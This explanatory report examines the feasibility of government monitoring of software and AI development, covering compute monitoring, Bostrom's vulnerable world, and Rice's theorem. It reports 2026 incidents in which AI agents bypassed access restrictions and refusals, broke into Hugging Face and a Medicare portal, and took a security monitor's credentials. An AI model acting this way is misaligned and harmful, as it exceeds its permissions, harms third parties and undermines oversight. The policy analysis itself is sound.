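# Continuous Government Monitoring of Software Development: Feasibility, Costs and the Case Against It

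## What does continuous government monitoring of software development mean?

Continuous government monitoring of software development is the ongoing observation of programming work, or of the computers that carry it out, by officials or by automated systems that report to them. Governments already test some software, read companies' reports about it and prosecute people who misuse it. Continuous monitoring would also let them see the work as it happens and perhaps notice something dangerous before anyone finishes building it. Most recent proposals concern artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect future AI systems to be capable of catastrophic harm and doubt that anyone could recall such a system once copies were in circulation.

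Beyond that, the proposals have little in common. They range from state monitoring of everyone who writes a program to a few inspectors based at a few AI companies.

### Tests, audits, licences and investigations

Most outside scrutiny of advanced AI has so far consisted of tests before release. A developer lets an evaluator query a nearly finished model through a software interface, and the evaluator tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out everything that depends on how the company uses the model internally. Models can also cause harm before release. In 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

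An audit can examine more than a test can, including a company's records, security and decision-making, but it describes the company only as it was on the date of the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose auditing slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, adding reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and reserving automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Only the automated monitoring is continuous in the sense used here.

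Monitoring is different from licensing, which gives developers permission to work. A state can grant a licence based on paperwork and never check the work afterwards, and it can monitor work that needs no licence. The two are often combined, since a licensing rule has little effect unless someone can detect the developers who never applied. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares plans, including one that combines regulatory oversight with licences for large AI projects. A licensing rule can stop people from working, which monitoring alone does not, and the objections to each are different.

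An investigation starts from harm that has already happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also report that there was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Good continuous records would have made the work easier, but it would still have been an investigation rather than monitoring.

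Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, are a borderline case. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system the company uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Day to day this must have looked a lot like continuous monitoring, but it had an end date, which makes it closer to an audit. Charnock and colleagues want such arrangements to become permanent. Even then they would not be government monitoring, because the evaluators are private and the companies invite them in. Under their proposal, a government body would hear only about particularly serious or unresolved problems that other mechanisms had failed to fix. A resident inspector, by contrast, is a government official stationed permanently at the site.

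### Training, weights and FLOP

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start with values that do nothing useful and have computers adjust them repeatedly, using an enormous body of text or other data, until the output improves. This computation is called a training run. Ordinary program code controls the process, but a person who read all of that code would not learn what the finished model could do. This makes it hard to find dangerous AI by inspecting source code.

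Running a trained model, or inference, means feeding it an input and calculating an answer from the weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the total is large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough capacity to generate around ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. The same data centre may do both training and inference, so an observer who knows only that it is busy cannot tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

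A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true total would be lower. An inspector who knows how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they ran can therefore calculate the maximum size of the run without reading any code, which is much of the appeal of monitoring computation, or "compute".

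A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer must report, register or obtain permission. Such a threshold quickly becomes outdated because the largest models use more computation each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that continued and a legislature set its threshold at the size of today's largest run, the largest run three years later would be almost seventy times bigger, and presumably many more developers would have exceeded the threshold.

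Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or further train these open-weight models without asking the developer or leaving a trace in the developer's logs. Barnett and colleagues note that preventing the use of a model is very hard once its weights are public.

### Four scopes

Universal monitoring covers everyone who develops software, whatever they are building. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025), which rests on large surveys together with employment and website statistics, puts the number at 48.4 million people worldwide. In an earlier article, SlashData (2025) gave just over 31 million for the start of 2022 and about 47 million for the start of 2025, so a monitoring agency would have been chasing a population that grew by half in three years. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) claims far more, over 180 million developers on that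 one code-hosting site. Heise online, in *GitHub* (2025), calls them users, which is probably nearer the mark, since people can open accounts and then hardly write any code. The agency would collect source code, and perhaps activity logs from the machines on which people write it. GitHub alone holds 630 million projects, to which developers pushed nearly a billion sets of changes in 2025, and plenty of software never goes near GitHub. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed surveillance of whole populations, programmers or not, which would be wider still.)

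A narrower scheme would monitor only AI researchers. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, list two such measures. One is to track the location and affiliation of key researchers, so that none can join a secret project unnoticed. The other is to monitor researchers' computers and activities for compliance with research rules. The reasoning is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and a government that only counts chips would miss this.

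How many people that means depends on who counts as an AI researcher. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, adapting, scaling or deploying AI systems as of March 2026. This excludes the much larger group who only use AI tools at work. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) uses research output instead, and counts about 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States. The 21 countries in its chart, which excludes China, have roughly 523,000 in total. If AI developers are spread across those countries in the same proportions as authors and inventors, CSET's figure would scale up to about 1.2 million people across the 21 countries. This is a crude extrapolation, but it gives the order of magnitude. "Key" researchers would be a small fraction of the total, and their number would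 depend on whom the list's compiler chose to include.

Compute monitoring observes chips and data centres rather than the people who write code. It applies to the owners and operators of data centres and collects mostly hardware information: how many chips there are, where they are, how heavily they are used and possibly what type of job they are running. Barnett and colleagues distinguish periodic inspections, in which somebody visits to check the chip inventory, from ongoing monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, and only the latter is continuous. A draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence, which a later section examines, relies heavily on compute monitoring.

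There are few very large AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers 99 large ones. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its researchers work from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Outsiders can therefore find at least some of the largest sites without the owners' help. When the hub opened, the 13 American sites it covered held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

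Besides the largest facilities, there are many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a database the group no longer maintains, lists more than 500 facilities, but these made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total in March 2025. Epoch believes the sample is broadly representative. If so, a complete list would have contained roughly 2,500 to 5,000 facilities, and the burden of compute monitoring depends heavily on where a government sets the cut-off.

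The narrowest scope covers only frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the list of companies could change with any new release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, and a reasonable guess is that about ten companies do in total. Some recent laws also single out this group. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

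This scope covers few companies, but the monitoring is extensive. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators access to training environments, unreleased models, AI agent logs, incident reports, staff interviews and internal messaging channels. They concede that evaluators working on site will sometimes see sensitive material unrelated to the assessment. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be observed more closely than an ordinary programmer whose code passes through an automated filter.

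### Monitoring without watching developers

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) uses "monitoring" in a much milder sense than any of these. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, were concerned that technical progress kept catching governments off guard. They define monitoring as "operationalizing measurement over time", meaning that a government picks things worth measuring and keeps measuring them so that it notices change.

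Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin tones. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits. They propose that governments continuously test systems on the market, because vendors keep updating their products and earlier results may no longer hold. They would also have governments monitor research by counting papers in each subfield, tracking scores on standard tests, and reading publications to see how much data and computation new results took. They add that knowing where large amounts of computation are in use could give early notice of who is likely to build a highly capable system.

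None of this involves watching individual developers. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark limit the government to what an ordinary customer could find out about a product, with no privileged access to companies' intellectual property. They say security-related monitoring may, however, use classified data or confidential exchanges with industry.

It would be odd to call this surveillance, and the usual objections to surveillance barely apply. But it cannot do the main thing writers on catastrophic risk want. A customer sees a product only once it is for sale, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. The proposal arguably only half fits the definition at the head of this section, because the observation is official and ongoing but mainly covers products and publications, and shows work in progress only indirectly.

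### Why the scope matters

Universal monitoring raises the questions of whether officials could make sense of a billion code changes a year and whether a free society should let them try. Those questions have little bearing on a proposal to count chips at a hundred sites, where an inspector need not open any files. Conversely, Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site examination is common in nuclear power and banking, which is decent evidence that officials could work inside AI companies but no evidence that a state could supervise 48 million programmers. Much of the disagreement about monitoring seems to be between critics who picture the state reading everyone's code and proponents who picture cameras in a data centre, and both may be right about the kind of monitoring they have in mind.

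Monitoring that starts with a narrow scope could still widen, though. Barnett and colleagues hope that consumer computers would stay outside any monitoring regime, except if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computation. Watching large data centres would then miss the danger, and a government would have to either accept the risk or monitor more computers. They take this as a reason to start early and keep the target narrow, since controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures. Someone who distrusts governments could take the same possibility as a reason not to start. A person can consistently accept compute monitoring and reject universal monitoring, but they still have to decide what should happen if dangerous AI becomes cheap to build.

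## Why would anyone propose it?

People who propose that governments monitor programmers usually start from a different concern. They fear that a handful of people could use some technology to do enormous harm, and they conclude that gentler remedies are all too weak. This argument is older than today's AI, and its best-known version is mostly about bombs and germs. More recently, people have added a more modest reason, which is that governments learn about dangerous events at AI companies weeks or months late.

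### Giving up a technology, and checking that everyone has

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, set out an early version of the argument in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy (2000) feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, partly because their products might copy themselves and because the knowledge behind them is easy to copy, whereas uranium has to be mined. He considered emigrating to other planets and building defensive shields, but thought the shields would be about as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, which meant leaving the most dangerous technologies undeveloped and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

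A promise to abandon a line of research means little if nobody can check it. Joy thought checking generally becomes harder the more the forbidden work looks like permitted work. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to check because civil and military uses were reasonably distinct and a test gave off radioactivity that others could measure. He expected companies to pursue the new technologies everywhere, for profit, so enforcing relinquishment would take something like the verification regime for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale" and covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom. He suggested new protections for intellectual property to make it bearable, and wanted a code of ethics under which scientists would blow the whistle on each other.

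Universal monitoring is not a big step from there. By Joy's rule, software is close to the worst case, because people write dangerous and harmless programs on the same machines in the same languages.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He held that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. His approach needs much less policing, but it means the dangerous work goes ahead.

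### Surveillance in the early AI risk literature

Fifteen years later, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals that had accumulated for dealing with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues wrote their plans for halting AI a decade later, so he was unlikely to be looking for reasons to dismiss the risk.

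Many of the regulatory proposals in the survey start with a committee. Roman Yampolskiy himself had suggested review boards for AGI research, like those that vet medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervision to a ban. Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid any project posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan was a treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend research once experts agreed there was reasonable concern. It included mechanisms for monitoring abuses and overseeing scientific publications.

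A committee can only rule on work that it knows about, and surveillance is proposed as a way to find the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it under the heading "International mass surveillance", starting from the premise that regulation must hold worldwide because a single uncooperative country might bring about the catastrophe. They summarise Carl Shulman's suggestion that early AI systems could sift data from wiretaps and mass surveillance to make sure nobody was developing anything more advanced. He also suggested that AI inspectors could have unlimited access to state secrets, provided that they could report only treaty violations.

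Sotala and Yampolskiy call large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubt that the public would accept it for the sake of AGI risk alone. They add that if governments build such a system for other reasons, it might also be used to monitor AI. They also raise practical objections. No clear line separates AGI from ordinary AI, so it is hard to say what to look for. Developers who think the rules are silly may follow only the letter of them. People may sabotage a system that invades their privacy too much, and removing personal details from the data does not reliably protect privacy, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets.

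According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, how much surveillance a government would need depends on how easily someone could build AGI in secret. Several writers they cite thought an AGI project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which less elaborate surveillance might plausibly detect. Their reply has held up rather well for the largest systems, since Epoch AI can now find data centres in satellite images.

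An arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes, and they mildly favour regulation, though they admit that they do not know which kind would work. They reject relinquishment as unworkable, because no society has ever permanently given up a technology with so many uses. But the part on relinquishment contains the survey's most prescient suggestion. Gwern Branwen had pointed out that progress in computing depends on a small number of very expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. This is most of the reasoning behind compute monitoring, and it appeared years before anyone drafted a treaty around the idea.

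### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a much more careful case for watching everybody. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

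According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone abhors, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

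There are four types of vulnerability:

- "Easy nukes" (Type-1): destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it are enough to bring it about.
- "Safe first strike" (Type-2a): powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating, as two nuclear powers would if whoever attacked first came through more or less unharmed.
- "Worse global warming" (Type-2b): a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, and the total is ruinous.
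- "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0): a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people who think the benefits outweigh the costs go ahead and are wrong. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter.

Bostrom then considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

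He thinks the first is hopeless in its general form, because inventive activity would have to stop nearly everywhere and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does recommend slowing down dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. But if the weapon stays easier to build than the defence, this only delays the danger.

Changing people's motives is weak for a more interesting reason. Suppose a programme of moral improvement halved the number of people willing to destroy a civilisation. Bostrom guesses that this would cut the risk from easy destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would require. It might take one or it might take thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty below the present number covers three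 factors of ten, the risk falls by 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, and if it covers six, by 5 per cent. (The choice of three and six is a reconstruction, but it reproduces his figures.)

That leaves policing and governance. For easy nukes, the argument arrives at policing by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other people will rediscover the idea, and controlling the materials fails if they are already in every home. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, arresting them afterwards would be little use. The state would have to stop them while they were still preparing, and because it could not know in advance who they were, it would have to watch everyone in real time. The system would also have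 to be in place beforehand, since in a bad case control might be needed within hours or days of a discovery's publication.

Bostrom illustrates this with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI identifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom thinks the system may soon be affordable and gives an illustrative cost of $140 per person per year.

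The vignette describes monitoring of everything people do, which would include all software development. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens.

Bostrom's paper is not quite a proposal, though people often cite it as one. He says that it "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against. He claims to have found one reason for surveillance, whose strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he lists dangers, including despots who could no longer be overthrown. He also suggests starting with partial measures, such as monitoring scientists in certain biology laboratories. But readers understandably remember his arguments that one could build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off, and that accepting some added risk of totalitarianism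 might be worthwhile.

### Does AI fit the argument?

The case for watching individuals depends on a danger that one person, or a few, can cause with common materials. An open-weight AI model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be a lot like easy nukes. So would a way to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers.

Training the most capable models is nothing like that at present, because only a few frontier developers have the data centres for it. The obvious worry is that they are racing, and Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category as safe first strike in a footnote. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take more risk. The people involved are not lone fanatics but have normal motives and bad incentives, and freedom tags would record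 them doing their jobs.

Bostrom prescribes global governance for races. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much, and thinks it could as easily make matters worse, because states with strong control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars. But his remedy for a nuclear version of the problem still includes an inspection regime as intrusive as necessary, and he allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. This monitoring would target states and companies. An AI agreement that relied on counting chips would fit this part of his paper, and people could support it without accepting any part of the Panopticon.

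Bostrom's argument also fits AI training poorly for a reason that gets less attention. He says it supports the ability to suppress activities that a very large majority of people strongly condemn. Destroying a city is such an activity, but training an AI model is lawful and profitable, and many people want the result. He also says the feasibility of surveillance depends on whether officials can tell the dangerous activity from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. This is Joy's rule again, and it is also the objection in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey that no clear line separates AGI from other AI. A camera can recognise someone assembling a bomb from glass and metal if the recipe is known, but it is much less clear what it should look for when it watches a programmer. And if the danger is hidden, so that competent and cautious people sincerely believe a system is safe, an observer who knows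 no more than they do will believe it too.

So the argument for watching everyone applies to AI only if dangerous AI becomes cheap. That could happen, and Bostrom's argument for building the system in advance would then be somewhat persuasive. For now, his framework better supports inspecting a few large organisations.

### Two incidents in 2026

One can favour monitoring without expecting the end of civilisation. Two incidents in 2026 illustrate Whittlestone and Clark's worry about governments being caught by surprise better than any evidence they had in 2021. Both involved OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by browsing the web and running code.

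The better-known one is the attack on Hugging Face. It grew out of a set of internal cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

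OpenAI did not know either. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises the company's own timeline. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI found signs of an intrusion in its own network and began cancelling stolen credentials. It realised that its own agents had carried out the attack only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face for help with some of these credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, at most two weeks after the attack began. For four of those days the authorities had a report of a crime by an unidentified AI agent, and the company running the agent could not have told them whose it was.

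The other incident happened earlier and took far longer to come to light. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending was refused access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed the refusals and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the damage as limited, noting that the portal held aggregate statistics and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

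Emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament show where the delays occurred, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on 24 September, 97 days after the incident.

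### Would monitoring have shortened the delay?

To catch either attack, someone would have had to be reading the agents' logs. An inspector counting chips would have seen a busy data centre in both cases. Monitoring every programmer would probably have done no better, because the agents worked out the attacks themselves while running. Pre-release testing might also have missed the Hugging Face case because, according to CyberScoop, the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

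There is some reason to think this would have worked. A section heading in OpenAI's August technical report (2026) states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had adequate monitoring for its products and did not apply it to its research. But OpenAI has an interest in this claim and made it after the incident, and an attack is easier to recognise once you know it happened. Monitoring tools may also be targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

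If OpenAI's staff had warning signs weeks before the attack, as the same article's headline indicates, and did not prevent it, an official looking at the same signs might not have prevented it either. But an official with standing access could have decided what to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and warning signs from weeks before would fall outside that period.

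The 97 days in the Medicare case fall into three parts, and monitoring would affect each differently. The last 14 days, from OpenAI's email to Albanese's announcement, were a delay on Australia's side. Australian agencies took a day and a half to open that email, and a monitoring programme would have sent them more messages. Albanese has said that the investigation will examine why the government's systems failed to notice the breach. It took place on a government server, so detecting it there required no access to OpenAI.

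OpenAI accounted for the 29 days before that, from 12 August to 10 September. An official with access to the company's incident records could have passed the news on in August. OpenAI could have done so too if the law had required it to report such incidents within a few days, and a reporting duty is far cheaper and less intrusive than continuous monitoring. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised intrusion into computers.

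The longest part is the first 54 days, when apparently nobody knew. A reporting duty would not have helped, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Only a system that checked the agents' actions as they happened, or soon after, could have. OpenAI is much better placed to run one than any government, and its technical report lists enhanced monitoring and alerting among its plans. The argument for involving officials is that OpenAI had the records of the June breach all along but found the breach only after its agents had attacked another company.

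## Could a government monitor all software development?

A government that monitored every programmer would have OpenAI's problem of unread records on a far larger scale. It would have to find the developers, obtain their work, recognise the dangerous part and intervene before anyone finished it. Collecting most of the code looks feasible but expensive. Recognising danger in it is much harder, and more computers would only partly help.

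### Finding the developers

The figure of 48.4 million developers is an estimate and doesn't identify any of them. Estimates of the number of professional developers also vary widely. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* gives about 20.8 million for 2025, while Bilic Arar, in *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, reports that SlashData counted 36.5 million at the start of that year. The two companies presumably define a professional differently, but an agency that didn't know the number of professional developers to within 15 million would be far from able to list them.

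A government could start by having employers report the people they pay to write software. This would miss the ten million or so amateurs in SlashData's total, who matter because the argument for monitoring everyone rests on what a lone individual might do.

The population of developers is also changing quickly. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual figures, puts the number of developers on the site at over 225 million in September 2026. The United States had 38.3 million and India 32 million, and each had gained more than ten million in a year. Some of the growth seems to come from people who would not have called themselves programmers a few years ago. In GitHub's sample of public projects, the number from mining, quarrying and oil and gas has grown about 65-fold since 2022. A government monitoring all software development would have to decide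 whether a geologist who asks an AI agent for a program to tidy up her drilling data counts as a developer.

A single government would reach only some of these developers. About 17 per cent of GitHub's accounts, for example, are American. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking key AI researchers, but that is because there would be few people to track.

### Five places to look

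Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores the code and a record of every change. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Anyone can read the public repositories on GitHub, so a government could start by monitoring those without asking the developers for access.

A government that monitored only public repositories would see a small part of software development. In 2025, 63 per cent of GitHub's repositories were public, but 81.5 per cent of activity, which includes comments and reviews as well as code, took place in private ones, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*. If the law allowed it, a government could demand access to companies' private repositories from the hosting platform, but some firms keep their code on their own servers, and it would have to approach each of them separately.

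GitHub's total of nearly a billion commits for 2025 seems to have covered only public projects. @IT reports 34.3 billion commits across all projects in the year to September 2026. Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports 7.38 billion in September alone, or about 2,800 a second. Reviewing September's commits at one minute each would take about 770,000 people working full time.

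Computers can do the reading instead, and to some extent already do. Kumari writes that each upload can trigger thousands of reads by automated testing and code-scanning systems. GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in 2026 to keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. If one company can store and scan code on this scale, a rich state presumably could too.

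A monitoring program on every developer's own machine would collect more, including drafts the developer never uploads, but also personal letters and bank statements. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of surveilling AI researchers' computers as "medium", meaning that it would still take significant effort. They rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers as "low", the grade for measures that lack even working prototypes. They also give a "low" to software that monitors AI workloads, and warn that it may be easier to subvert than other methods. Determined developers, who are likely to be the ones the system is meant to catch, could work out of sight.

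Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, know who their customers are, how many machines each one uses and for how long. This information is useful for monitoring large AI projects but not ordinary software, much of which people can write and run on a laptop. Monitoring of chips and data centres therefore deserves separate treatment.

That leaves AI coding assistants, whose operators already handle much of the world's new code. AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn and 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google's engineers review the AI-generated code. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a podcast that the figure at his company is "90%-plus", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*.

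Both companies sell coding tools and are probably unusual. Thubron lists other firms with figures from 20 to 84 per cent and warns that the firms do not all count the same thing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. On GitHub, AI agents started over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. A fair guess is that AI writes about half of new code in late 2026.

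The assistants have an advantage for a monitoring agency over all the other places, because users tell them in ordinary language what they want a program to do. An official who read these requests would learn more about the program's purpose, and sooner, than one who read only the finished code. But users can omit the purpose or lie about it, and if they run open-weight models on private hardware, the model company has no record of their requests. Each company may also see only part of a project. Among users of GitHub's assistant who choose their own models, 61 per cent use more than one.

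### Why code rarely shows what it is for

An inspector who finds a program that encrypts every file on a computer may be looking at a backup tool or at ransomware, which criminals use to lock people's files and demand payment. The encryption code can be identical in both. The difference lies in who holds the key and whether the computer's owner agreed to the encryption, and the inspector may not be able to tell either from the code.

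AI research is even harder to judge, because the code used to train a model reveals little about the finished model. A method that halves the computation needed for training helps everyone who trains models, whatever they are building. Barnett and colleagues propose that governments ban some lines of algorithmic research, but they rate the task of defining and prohibiting them as only "medium" in readiness. Governments would need those definitions before they could detect prohibited work.

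### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, as if it settled the matter. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published it in 1953. He proved that if a question is about what programs do, rather than how they are written, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program.

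The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose a detector could perfectly identify programs that ever perform a certain forbidden act. For any program P that never performs it, someone could write a new program that runs P to the end and then performs the act. The new program performs the act if and only if P stops, so the detector would show whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

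The theorem still allows several kinds of checking. A detector could be right about 99.9 per cent of the programs people write, or could answer "don't know" in difficult cases. Engineers can prove that a particular program behaves correctly, and they do so for some critical software. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain password, or about what the program does in its first hour on a given input, which an inspector can find out by running it for an hour. A government could also require everyone to write in restricted languages that are easier to check, but it would have to forbid most ordinary programming.

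Rice's theorem, which concerns the behaviour of programs, does not prevent software inspectors from using imperfect tests, as police and customs officers do. But inspectors would need to know more than how code behaves. An inspector who could predict exactly what a piece of code would do might still not know what its author wanted it for, or whether the AI model it produced would be dangerous.

### Known patterns and new research

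Malware scanners examine enormous numbers of files every day and do it fairly well. They look for patterns taken from known malicious programs and for behaviour like that of earlier attacks. Criminals reuse code against many victims, so once an analyst has identified a program on one computer, scanners can look for it on all the others. GitHub's automatic check for exposed keys, the secret codes that give one program access to another, works similarly. GitHub ran 5.8 billion of these scans in the year to September 2026. It can scan on this scale because many kinds of key have a recognisable format.

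App stores add human reviewers, who can run a finished app and compare it with written rules. A reviewer can see that a torch app has no reason to ask for the user's contacts, because the app comes with a description of its purpose and the reviewer has seen thousands of other apps.

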